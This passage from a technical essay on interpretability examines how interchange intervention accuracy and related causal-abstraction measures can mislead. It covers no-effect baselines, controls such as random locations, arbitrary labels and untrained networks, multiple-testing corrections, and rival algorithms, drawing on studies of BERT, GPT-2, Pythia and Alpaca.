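- In network D, the output is 1 too low whenever a swap sets S1 to 18 and the base's own first two digits don't add up to 18.

| Network | IIA | Average error | Worst error | Failure rate for the worst value of S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one failed swap | 99.9999% | 0.000027 | 27 | 0.01% |
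| B: always 1 too high | 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| C: L1 carries only x | 10% | 3.3 | 9 | 90% |
| D: fails when S1 is set to 18 | 99.01% | 0.0099 | 1 | 99% |

Network A has the highest IIA but also the largest possible worst-case error. Network B has the lowest IIA, 0%, and the smallest worst-case error, 1. Despite its IIA, B may well represent x + y at L1 and use it correctly, with a small mistake in the last step.

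The final column uses the 2019 idea of averaging over sources and bases for each value of the variable, then taking the worst average. It picks out network D, which almost always fails for one value of S1. This failure barely affects IIA because only 10 of the 1,000 inputs begin with two nines.

Whether to use the average or the worst case depends on the purpose. A single large error matters to someone relying on the algorithm to rule out a dangerous output. But network A's one failure hardly matters for understanding how the network usually adds, and a worst-case measure would make a nearly perfect explanation look useless.

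### Which swaps, and which variables

Giving every intervention the same weight can favor one kind of test. In the task with two pairs of shapes, 97.6% of equally weighted interventions swap both intermediate variables, because there are far more ways to swap both than to swap just one. Many studies swap only one variable at a time, so their scores would not be comparable with one calculated this way.

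IIA also compares only the final outputs, whereas the exact criterion and the 2019 definition compare whole states of the algorithm, including its intermediate variables, unless the chosen distance ignores them. The difference does not matter for INFER, which has only one intermediate variable. It does matter for the tree in the 2021 study, because a network could give the right final answer after a swap without going through the algorithm's intermediate steps.

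### Testing the measures on known systems

These measures are hard to judge on trained networks because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, populations of predators and prey, electronic circuits and an old microprocessor. Only one is a neural network, a small transformer (the same type of network as BERT) whose weights a compiler generated from a program. For each system, the researchers wrote the correct explanation and made incorrect versions for comparison.

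They tested over thirty measures, many of which depend only on outputs or on the information a system contains. These often failed to separate good explanations from bad ones. Measures based on interventions did best overall.

Méloux and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). One version works like this:

1. Choose one or more variables of the explanation at random and set them to random values.
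2. Choose a state of the detailed system that translates to those values.
3. Run both models and measure the distance between the results, after translating the detailed one.
4. Repeat this many times and take the average.

In some runs, the procedure also puts random noise in place of parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, the noise should make no difference, a check that IIA does not include.

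The researchers then built six pairs of small models, each with a correct version and a version containing one planted error. Over 100 runs, they checked whether each measure gave the two versions significantly different scores.

| Planted error | IIA | CAE without noise in omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable changes the size of the output | missed | missed | detected |
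| Two omitted variables form a hidden backup route | missed | missed | detected |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but the next step compensates | missed | detected | detected |
| The explanation treats a variable with no effect as a cause | detected | detected | detected |
| The rule is wrong for a value that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| The explanation treats a real cause as having no effect | missed | detected | detected |

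The backup route shows why the noise is needed. In the explanation, X determines M, M determines Y, and two other variables, a and b, do nothing. In the faulty system, Y is true if M is true or if exactly one of a and b is true. Since a and b are normally both false, the extra route has no effect until someone changes one of them, so swapping M will never reveal it.

The compensating error is a less convincing objection to IIA for trained networks. The system doubles x to get m, then adds 3. The faulty explanation triples x to get m, then adds 3 to two-thirds of m. If the source has x = 2, m is 4 in the system and 6 in the explanation, but both output 7 after a swap, so IIA misses the error. CAE detects it because the researchers specified beforehand how values of m translate between the system and the explanation. In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which vector stands for which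 number, so calling a vector "4" or "6" is partly a matter of convention.

In the last two rows of the table, Méloux and colleagues report the opposite of what an ordinary interchange intervention should find. Such an intervention copies values that arise on real inputs, so it should miss an error about a value that no input produces. It should also detect a real cause that the explanation treats as having no effect, because the swap changes the system's output but not the explanation's. Their version of IIA may choose or copy values differently from the BERT studies, so its score of two out of six is not a good guide to how IIA performs in general.

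The evidence that IIA cannot detect effects of omitted parts is stronger than the evidence that CAE is a good general replacement, because the first claim follows from IIA's definition. The same researchers designed both CAE and the planted errors, and two of the six errors target the feature that CAE adds. In most of the benchmark systems, the explanation omits no parts, so the noise test applies only to a logic circuit and a model of interacting genes.

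Before applying the noise test to BERT, a researcher would also have to specify which parts of the network should have no effect, which neither BERT study did. The 2020 hypothesis assigns lexrel to a single vector, but the rest of the network still has to carry the word "not" to the output, so overwriting everything outside that vector with noise would destroy the answer even if the hypothesis were true.

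Any measure that relies on random samples needs many of them to find rare errors. The transformer's task was to rank the tokens in a list, and the faulty explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. This happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ, and the number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, finding an error that affects a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions. Network A fails on one pair in a million, so a 95% chance of finding that failure would require about three million random swaps, more than testing every pair once.

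### An exact match to a slightly different algorithm?

Writing exceptions into the algorithm can sometimes turn an approximate match into an exact one, but Beckers and colleagues show that correcting the algorithm doesn't always work if we keep the same variables.

In the counterexample, the detailed model has X1 determine X2 and X2 determine X3. The coarse model combines X1 and X3 into one variable, Y1, and calls X2 Y2. Changing Y1 can change Y2 because X1 affects X2, and changing Y2 can change Y1 because X2 affects X3. No algorithm that computes its variables in a fixed order can match both effects, but an algorithm in which only Y1 affects Y2 is still an approximate abstraction for some α. A similar problem could arise in a network if a researcher assigned one variable to a location that combines layers 3 and 9 and another to layer 6.

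We can also keep the algorithm and change the detailed model. If each variable of the algorithm has a separate set of detailed variables, we can always rewrite the rules of the detailed model so that the algorithm fits exactly. But this guarantees little about the original network, because the rewritten model may behave very differently inside.

### No threshold for "implements"

None of these definitions specifies how small the error must be for a network to count as implementing an algorithm. In the 2019 definition, α can be any number. If D is the difference between the final outputs on the addition task, and all outputs are between 0 and 27, then every algorithm is an approximate abstraction of every network when α = 27. Saying that a network approximately implements an algorithm therefore means very little without stating the size of the error and how it was measured.

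The researcher also chooses the cutoff η in the 2025 definition. Geiger and colleagues write that the correct measure "will depend on the situation" and suggest that safety might require a perfect match on some kinds of input but only a looser match on others. Méloux and colleagues do use fixed numbers, with an error of at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for an incorrect one. But they chose these after seeing how the measures scored on their benchmark, and they use them to compare measures, not to decide whether a network implements an algorithm.

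An explanation can have zero error without being useful. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, point out that merging all of a model's variables into one variable with a single possible value gives zero error, because the two routes then have only one possible answer and always agree.

They therefore suggest minimizing the sum of two terms, the abstraction error and a measure of how much information the simpler model loses. In their example, a model of stress, smoking and lung cancer becomes a model of smoking and cancer alone. The simpler model still predicts the effect of smoking exactly, so its error is zero, but its information loss is about 0.44. If the simpler model overstates the risk of cancer by 8 percentage points for both smokers and nonsmokers, its error rises to about 0.077. The researcher has to decide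 how much weight to give the lost information, so this approach doesn't supply a threshold either.

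## How much agreement would appear by chance?

The 2020 study includes one calculation of what chance would produce. Geiger and colleagues imagined a graph with one node for each of MoNLI's 2,678 examples, in which a coin flip for every pair of nodes decides whether an edge joins them. The expected number of cliques of size k in such a graph is

$$\binom{2678}{k} \times 2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

The first factor is the number of ways to choose k examples, and the second is the probability that every pair among them gets an edge. The expected number of cliques of size k is about 575 for k = 17, about 0.65 for k = 18, and about 10⁻¹¹ for k = 21. The largest clique in a coin-flip graph therefore usually has 17 or 18 members, while the largest one found for BERT has 98.

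### Why the coin-flip graph is easy to beat

Geiger and colleagues use the coin flips to represent what we would see if a swap randomized BERT's answer. If anything, this makes the chance cliques too large. An edge requires the right answer in both directions, and two random answers are both right only a quarter of the time. At that rate, the largest clique would usually have about 10 members.

The bigger problem is that swaps, unlike coin flips, are not independent. Every swap at a location uses the same 2,678 vectors, one for each example. If BERT produces nearly the same vector for two examples, those vectors will have nearly the same effect when swapped into any other run, whatever they represent. Successes therefore come in blocks, which contain large cliques. Beating the coin flips shows that the successes follow some pattern, which is true of almost any location, including one that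 has no effect.

### A location that does nothing

A location where swaps don't affect the network's output can still produce large cliques, because a swap there counts as a success whenever the algorithm predicts no change. MoNLI contains every example in both orders, so lexrel is forward in 1,339 examples and reverse in the other 1,339. If the network answers them all correctly, a location with no effect matches INFER on exactly half of the 7.2 million pairs.

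The 1,339 forward examples form an interchange-consistent subset, and so do the 1,339 reverse ones, although neither subset contains an impactful pair. If the network got a tenth of the examples wrong, each subset would still have about 1,200 members. By the coin-flip formula, a clique of 1,339 would appear in fewer than one in 10^268,000 graphs. A researcher who relied on that formula alone would report a very strong result for a location that has no effect.

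The score of such a location is the no-effect baseline. If the network makes no mistakes, this baseline equals the share of pairs that are not impactful, so it varies a lot from task to task.

| Task and variable | No-effect baseline |
|---|---|
| Adding three digits, x + y | 6.7% |
| MoNLI, lexrel | 50% |
| "(1 and 2) or 3", final answer | 53% |
| Logical AND, either input | 75% |

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% would be impressive for addition, but for AND, intervening on a location that has no effect on the output would score higher.

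A score above the baseline doesn't establish what a location holds. Li and colleagues found that one GPT-2 location tracked only fact 3, yet it scored about 78% for the final answer, well above the baseline of 53%.

### Separate scores for impactful pairs

One remedy is to report impactful pairs separately, as PLOT does. A location with no effect scores 0% on those pairs and 100% on the rest. But the score on impactful pairs can also mislead on its own, because a swap may change the answer just by disrupting the network. MoNLI has only two labels, so for an impactful pair, any change in the answer is the change that INFER predicts.

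None of the locations in this table holds lexrel, but all of them have the same IIA.

| What a swap does | Impactful pairs | Other pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Makes the network answer at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always switches the answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Geiger and colleagues report that the AND network from the 2022 paper has an IIA of 81.25%, or 26 successes in 32 swaps. Swaps with no effect would succeed 24 times, for a score of 75%.

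| What the algorithm predicts | Swaps | Successes in the AND network | Successes with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes from true to false | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The answer changes from false to true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer stays the same | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| All | 32 | 26 | 24 |

After a swap, the network's two units add up to more than 1 only if both inputs are true in both the base and the source. So whenever the base and source differ, the network outputs false, regardless of what the algorithm predicts. It gets half of the impactful swaps right because "false" happens to be the correct answer for those four.

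The network is closer to the algorithm than this suggests. The sums that should exceed 1 are all at least 0.95, and a single training step was enough to fix them. The IIA doesn't show this, because it would be the same if the sums were far below 1.

### How little one impactful edge guarantees

Both BERT studies dealt with the no-effect problem by requiring each subset to contain at least one impactful edge. This rule excludes the subsets of 1,339 but still allows subsets in which nearly every success comes from an intervention that has no effect.

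The 2020 study's largest subset would satisfy the rule even if 97 of its 98 examples were forward and one was reverse. A location with no effect would then match INFER on 98% of the swaps, compared with about half if the examples were evenly split. Success on all 9,506 swaps is therefore much stronger evidence if the split was even.

The impactful pairs in the lopsided subset would also all involve the same example, so one odd vector could account for them. Suppose BERT answers "entailment" by default, but one example's vector is so unusual that it makes BERT answer "neutral" in any run. If the subset consists of that example and 97 ordinary entailments, none of which contain "not", all 9,506 swaps can succeed even though only one of the 98 vectors affects BERT's answer.

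The subsets were probably not this extreme, since the paper reports "many" impactful pairs in each. An appendix figure shows the word pairs in the largest subset with the premise's word first, so a reader could work out the split from it with some effort.

The rule guarantees even less for the 2021 study. Changing the relation between two noun phrases may not change the final answer, because the rest of the sentence can determine it. A clique can therefore contain several different relations and still have only one impactful edge.

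Li and colleagues accept groups in which 98% of pairs succeed, and this tolerance for failures creates another loophole. At a location with no effect, a group of all 1,339 forward examples plus 13 reverse ones would qualify, since only 1.9% of its pairs would fail. This group contains both values of lexrel, but every impactful swap in it fails. The search should therefore also require a minimum success rate on the impactful pairs within each group.

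### Random locations

The baselines so far come from arithmetic. A researcher can also measure one by running the same swaps at randomly chosen locations.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests whether GPT-2 follows a proposed algorithm when completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had proposed the algorithm and named the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry it out. The paper trains the model further to concentrate the behavior in fewer connections. It then uses swaps to check whether changing the variable assigned to those heads changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

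When the researchers swapped the heads assigned to the algorithm's output variable, IIA was 0.995 for the specially trained model, 0.985 for a comparison circuit and 0.995 for the unmodified model. These scores are too similar to distinguish the three. For the intermediate variable, they also swapped randomly chosen heads, and IIA fell to between 0.01 and 0.04. Such low scores suggest that almost all the test pairs called for a changed answer, so a high score on this test would be hard to get by chance.

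Randomly chosen units can also do surprisingly well. Asiaee tested a version of the simplified digit-recognition network that kept 256 of the layer's 512 units, chosen at random. As before, each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped in the mild test and 50% in the heavy one.

| How the simplified layer was made | Agreement, mild swaps | Agreement, heavy swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
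| Merge units using a learned formula | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

After only 249 mild swaps, Asiaee's method could certify that the random version agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. The certificate is correct, but the same certificate for a carefully chosen set of units would be no evidence that the choice mattered. Comparing the chosen units with random ones provides that evidence, and here the chosen units have an advantage of about 4 percentage points under mild swaps.

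### Arbitrary labels

Random locations are not a sufficient control when a method searches for the best location, because the search itself can produce a good score. To address this problem for probes, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task with arbitrary labels in 2019, and the 2020 study used it for its probes.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts the idea to swaps. It uses 29 English grammar tasks and Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are". A successful swap makes the model continue the base with "are".

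They didn't copy the whole vector. They chose a single direction in the space of activations and changed only the base vector's component along it, setting it to the source's value. They compared seven ways of choosing the direction, including these:

- Distributed alignment search tries to find the direction for which swaps best produce the desired output. It is the only one of the seven methods that trains on the results of swaps.
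- A linear probe finds a direction that separates the two kinds of sentence, without looking at what the model outputs after a swap.
- A random direction serves as a baseline.

The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap changes the odds of the two continuations. If the model gave "is" nine times the probability of "are" before the swap and the reverse afterward, the odds changed by a factor of 81, and the score is about 4.4. A swap with no effect scores 0. Each method had 400 training examples per task and 100 separate test examples. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took each method's score at the part of the sentence where it did best, then averaged these scores over the layers.

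The control task keeps the sentences but replaces the two continuations with unrelated words. In a task about pronouns, for example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". Nothing in the model's training should connect a sentence about John with "dog" and one about Jane with "give", so success on the control task reflects the power of the method. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

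| Model size | Score: alignment search | Score: probe | Score: random direction | Selectivity: alignment search | Selectivity: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 0.05 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Alignment search did much better than random directions. But in the largest model, about three-quarters of its effect also appeared with the arbitrary words, and the probe was more selective.

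One task given to the smallest model shows how misleading a search can be. The model should continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", and "The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "never". It chose correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Swapping the whole vector had almost no effect, with a score of 0.10. Alignment search still found a direction that scored 5.50, but its selectivity was only 1.13. If Arora and colleagues had reported only the 5.50, readers might have concluded that the model has a clear mechanism for a rule it mostly gets wrong.

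The BERT studies copied whole vectors and did not train anything on the results of swaps, so they were much less exposed to this problem. But they searched over locations and subsets, and a control with arbitrary labels would have measured how much agreement that search could produce by chance.

### Untrained networks

Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned any algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test:

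1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Give the network new random weights, apply the same method and record the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B random networks, and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. Call this number m.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 can be enough for a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

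The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. The first kind predicted whether a movie review was positive or negative from BERT's activations, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction.

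For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The paper points out that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and random layers preserve it. Comparing BERT with guessing instead of with random networks would credit it with information that was already in the input.

The third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. This time, the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model clearly outperformed the random ones, so it seems to learn something about geography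 beyond what is in the word vectors.

These experiments use probes, which only read information from a network, but swaps can go wrong in the same way. Arora and colleagues found that alignment search had an effect even in a newly initialized Pythia model, and they note that Wu and colleagues saw something similar in 2023. A flexible enough alignment map can even achieve a perfect score on a random network.

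An untrained network would probably be an easy control to beat for the whole-vector swaps in the BERT studies. It fails the task, so the search has few correct answers from which to build a clique that includes a changed output. The 2021 comparison with a BiLSTM has the same weakness. A control that keeps the trained network but scrambles the labels would be harder to beat.

### Correcting for the number of tries

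The original dead-salmon result came from testing many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and the 2025 paper reproduces the mistake on purpose. It runs 300 movie reviews through a BERT with random weights, breaks each layer's activations into components, and tests whether each component correlates with the review's sentiment. Some correlations are "significant" at the 0.05 level, as expected with so many tests. The paper says they would not be expected to survive a standard correction.

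If a researcher tests 36 locations, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. The simplest fix is to divide the threshold by the number of locations tested, giving 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. Asiaee recommends reporting the corrected margins next to the uncorrected scores, so readers can see how much the selection matters. To save computing time, a researcher can stop testing a location once it is clearly scoring worse than the others.

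Dividing the threshold works poorly with the test on random networks, because a p-value as low as 0.0014 requires at least 719 of them. It takes less computation to repeat the entire search in each random network, including the choice of the best location, and compare the trained network's best score with the random networks' best scores. Each best score then comes from the same number of tries, so no further correction is needed, and 20 random networks are again enough.

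Repeating the 2020 study's search would mean trying the 36 locations and the values of α from 1 to 10, and rerunning the greedy search for subsets. The coin-flip calculation allows for the number of possible subsets, which its first factor counts, but not for the choice of location.

### Which controls the BERT studies had

| Control | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for impactful pairs | No, but each subset needed an impactful edge | Yes, in plots, and each clique needed an impactful edge |
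| Random locations | No | No, but the plots compare many candidate locations |
| Arbitrary labels | For probes only | For probes only |
| Untrained network | No | No, but it tested a BiLSTM and a BERT without fine-tuning |
| Correction for the number of tries | No | No |

The 2021 study was better controlled. In its plots, swaps that were predicted to cause a change succeeded at only a few locations. Neither a location with no effect nor a coin flip would explain this pattern.

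Both studies used control tasks for their probes but not for their swaps. In 2020, the researchers could have added a control without running any new swaps, because they had already run all 7 million at their chosen location. For each pair of words, such as "pug" and "dog", they could have tossed a coin to decide which order counts as "forward". A swap would then succeed if BERT's answer changed exactly when these made-up values differed. Running the same clique search on the made-up values, perhaps a hundred times, would have shown how large a subset the search finds when there is no lexrel to find. The actual subset of 98 examples would be strong evidence for lexrel if the largest of these subsets had about 20 examples, but very weak evidence if they often had 80 or 90.

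## Would a different algorithm have fitted the network as well?

Beating a chance baseline shows that swaps at a location affect the output systematically, but a different algorithm might predict the same effects. If a location passes 90% of swaps under one algorithm, any other algorithm that predicts the same outputs on those swaps also scores 90%. The result favors one algorithm only if their predictions differ on some swaps, so researchers need to score both on the same swaps and look at those where they disagree.

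The 2021 study made a limited comparison between its algorithm and 22 close variants. The 2020 study scored only INFER, which looks up the relation between the two changed words (lexrel) and reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

### A rival for the 2020 study: the word itself

The location in the 2020 study was the vector at layer 3 above the changed word in the hypothesis. This early in the network, the vector may still mostly represent that word. In a rival algorithm, the vector would represent only the word, and later layers would compare the word with its counterpart in the premise and then take any "not" into account. Geiger and colleagues did not score this rival, so the comparison below is a new analysis.

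In one pair from MoNLI, the study's dataset, the premise "The three children are not holding plants" entails the hypothesis "The three children are not holding flowers". Suppose the source is a pair that goes from "trees" to "plants". Under INFER, the swap changes the relation from reverse to forward, and the "not" turns this into neutral. Under the rival, the swap only replaces "flowers" with "plants", so the network compares "not holding plants" with itself and the answer is still entailment.

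The table gives both predictions for four swaps, with INFER's first. The words in parentheses are the ones the network would compare under the rival algorithm.

| Base words | Source words | No "not" in the base | "Not" in the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant, flower | plant, tree (plant, tree) | neutral / neutral | entailment / entailment |
| flower, plant | tree, plant (flower, plant) | entailment / entailment | neutral / neutral |
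| plant, flower | tree, plant (plant, plant) | entailment / entailment | **neutral / entailment** |
| flower, plant | plant, tree (flower, tree) | neutral / neutral | **entailment / neutral** |

In the first two rows, the base and source have the same relation, and the accounts agree with or without "not". In the last two rows, the swap changes the relation, and the accounts agree only when the base has no "not". (This assumes that BERT treats flowers and trees as unrelated and answers "neutral". It may have learned to answer "contradiction" instead.)

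Whether the two accounts make the same prediction also depends on the choice of words. If the base goes from "flower" to "plant" and the source from "plant" to "flower", the network compares "flower" with itself under the rival account. The predictions then differ only if the base lacks "not". They can also differ when the source's words have the same relation as the base's but are unrelated to them. If the source goes from "pug" to "dog", the network compares "flower" with "dog" under the rival account, which predicts neutral, while INFER predicts entailment for a base without "not".

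Most of the 7.2 million swaps in the study combine unrelated words. On these, the rival algorithm always predicts neutral, while INFER does so about half the time. A location that held only the hypothesis word would therefore match INFER on roughly half of all swaps, so a high overall score would have been strong evidence against the rival.

But the study reported subsets, and the rival can produce those too. One example is the set of all sentences without "not" that go from "flower" to "plant" or from "plant" to "tree". If the location held only the word, every swap among these sentences would still match INFER. The subset would contain both values of lexrel and many changed outputs, as the study required. Its examples would also share a small vocabulary, like those in the study's largest subset.

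Including sentences with "not" doesn't necessarily distinguish the two accounts. A subset could combine plant-to-flower sentences that contain "not" with pug-to-dog sentences that don't. The correct answer for all of them is entailment. Under both accounts, a swap within either group doesn't change the answer, and a swap between the groups changes it to neutral.

Only swaps with "not" in the base, a source with the opposite relation, and related words could have decided the matter, as in the last two rows of the table. Geiger and colleagues ran about 1.6 million relation-changing swaps into sentences with "not" (1,202 bases times 1,339 sources), and some of these must have used related words. But they don't report the success rate for the swaps with related words, or how many fall within the four subsets.

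The later test on another BERT gives some reason to take the rival seriously. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports that part of a vector that passed every test for lexrel turned out to store the two words separately. However, that part was at a different location and held both words rather than one.

### Four algorithms for one price task

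Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, compared several algorithms on the same task. They studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it to say yes only if an item's price fell between two given amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

- The lower-bound check has one variable, for whether the price is above the lower amount.
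- The two-check algorithm has a second variable, for whether the price is below the upper amount.
- The midpoint algorithm finds the middle of the range and answers yes if the price is within half the range's width of it.
- The range algorithm stores both amounts as a single variable and compares the price with them.

All four give the same answers to ordinary questions, but they can give different answers after a swap. The first row below is Wu and colleagues' example, and the other two extend it. In every row, the base range is $2.50 to $7.50 and the correct answer before the swap is no.

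| Base price | Source | Lower-bound check | Midpoint | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $9.50, range $3.50 to $8.50 | yes | no | no |
| $8.00 | $9.50, range $3.50 to $8.50 | no | yes | yes |
| $8.75 | $9.50, range $3.00 to $9.00 | no | no | yes |

In the first row, the source price is above the source's lower amount. Copying that result into the base makes the algorithm treat $1.50 as high enough, and it answers yes because $1.50 is also below $7.50. Copying the source's midpoint or range instead leaves $1.50 too low, so the answer stays no.

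For each algorithm, Wu and colleagues trained a search procedure on 20,000 pairs to find the part of a vector that, when swapped, gave results closest to the algorithm's predictions. They then tested that part on 1,000 new pairs. As a baseline, they replaced the learned part with a random one.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random part |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound check | 0.90 | 0.50 |
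| Two checks | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A score of 0.72 might have looked like decent partial support for the range algorithm if nobody had tested the others. The gap is wider when each score is compared with its baseline. The two algorithms with boundary checks beat their baselines by about 0.4, and the other two by only about 0.1. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against both amounts.

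They also tested whether the locations they found would work in new settings. The location for the lower-bound check, found using one price range, had an IIA of 0.95 on another. For the two-check algorithm, IIA was 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In a network with random weights, the same search reached an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the scores of the two worse-fitting algorithms in Alpaca. But the random network's IIA fell to 0 in the new settings, so these tests revealed a false match that could have been missed using IIA from the original setting alone.

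The comparison has two weaknesses. Wu and colleagues generated a separate set of pairs for each algorithm, so the four scores come from different tests. Scoring all the algorithms on pairs like those in the first table would have been more direct. They also searched only from the first digit of the price onward, but the range comes before the price in the prompt. Alpaca could store the range as a unit at an earlier token and use it for the checks. The low score for the range algorithm therefore applies only to the locations they searched.

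Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the algorithms they thought of, and that even an algorithm with an IIA of 100% is "perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### Work since the Alpaca study

In 2025, Huang and colleagues used the two-check algorithm in their price task with a newer Llama model. Swaps based on the algorithm helped predict which of the model's answers were wrong. This is further evidence that the algorithm is useful, but it isn't a comparison with the other three.

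*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) applies the same search to two candidate variables, the position of a name and the name itself, in a task where a model has to supply the right name. For the position, the search selected about 15% of the dimensions at one place in layer 8. For the name, it selected about 47% at one place in layer 9. The network could use both variables, first finding the position and then using it to retrieve the name.

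Many later tests keep the algorithm fixed and compare other things, such as methods or versions of a model. *MIB* compares methods for finding a given variable. In August 2026, *Circuit Condensation* compared versions of GPT-2 under one published algorithm for completing sentences with a name. Swapping the algorithm's intermediate variable gave an IIA of 0.930 for the specially trained version, 0.735 for a comparison circuit and 0.645 for the unmodified model. The last score is low enough that another algorithm could fit the unmodified model much better.

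### Small networks with several perfect explanations

Even when an algorithm gets a perfect score, another may fit the network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true.

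Two algorithms were tested on this network, and both fitted it with an IIA of 1. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and returns true if both of these are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and returns true if either is true. There were 159 ways to match their variables to units that gave a perfect fit.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits (parts of the network that give the right answers on their own) and then interpreting the units inside them. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

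They repeated the experiment with many small networks:

- In another "exclusive or" network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas fitted perfectly.
- Networks with three units per hidden layer fitted 2.7 algorithms on average.
- When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700.
- Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.
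- Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the number stopped falling clearly after four functions.

The counts somewhat overstate how many real rivals there are. Two of the four formulas in the second example are "not (A and B), and (A or B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". They use the same units and differ only in which state of each unit counts as "true". The other two are also relabelings of each other. The four formulas therefore amount to two algorithms, one of which is the other with a redundant step added. The two algorithms in the main example are a better example of real rivals, because "A or B" and "A but not B" are different quantities.

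The test is also fairly easy to pass. The four possible inputs give only 16 combinations of base and source for each variable. As the researchers define it, IIA involves swapping one variable at a time and checking only the final output, so swapping two at once might rule out some of the matches.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they couldn't enumerate the algorithms for a network that size. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In the BERT studies, the algorithms matched only some of the swaps, so more rival algorithms could fit equally well than if the match had been perfect.

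### Choosing swaps on which the candidates disagree

If several algorithms fit the results so far, running more random swaps may be a slow way to choose between them. In September 2026, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, proposed a method that looks for the most informative interventions:

1. Start with all the candidate algorithms that fit the ordinary data.
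2. Find the cheapest intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results.
3. Carry it out on the network and discard the candidates that were wrong.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the correct algorithm was among the candidates at the start, all the remaining ones agree with the network on every allowed intervention within the limit. Several algorithms may remain, but the differences between them don't affect the results of any of those interventions.

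The main experiment uses images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two the network must classify as at least 5 or below 5. In the images used for the audit, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could answer correctly using either shape or color, and its accuracy on such images cannot show which it uses. Networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind, but their answers disagreed with the shapes on 26% of images in which the researchers had edited one digit.

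The researchers audited 18 networks on 10 images each. Their method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, with a total size of 4.0, where size reflects how much each edit changes the image. Choosing at random among edits that separated the candidates gave a total of 5.3, and choosing among all edits without regard to disagreement gave 33.9. Whenever the correct description was among the candidates, the final guarantee was right.

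The guarantee can fail without warning if all the candidates share a mistake. In three of the networks, the researchers added a separate route for the first digit, so that an internal unit every candidate relied on had no effect. The candidates agreed about what this unit did, so testing it would not have separated them. At the highest cost limit, 97% of the audits that allowed changes to the unit ended with a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these. The method therefore needs random swaps as well as swaps that separate the candidates, because random swaps can show that all the candidates are wrong.

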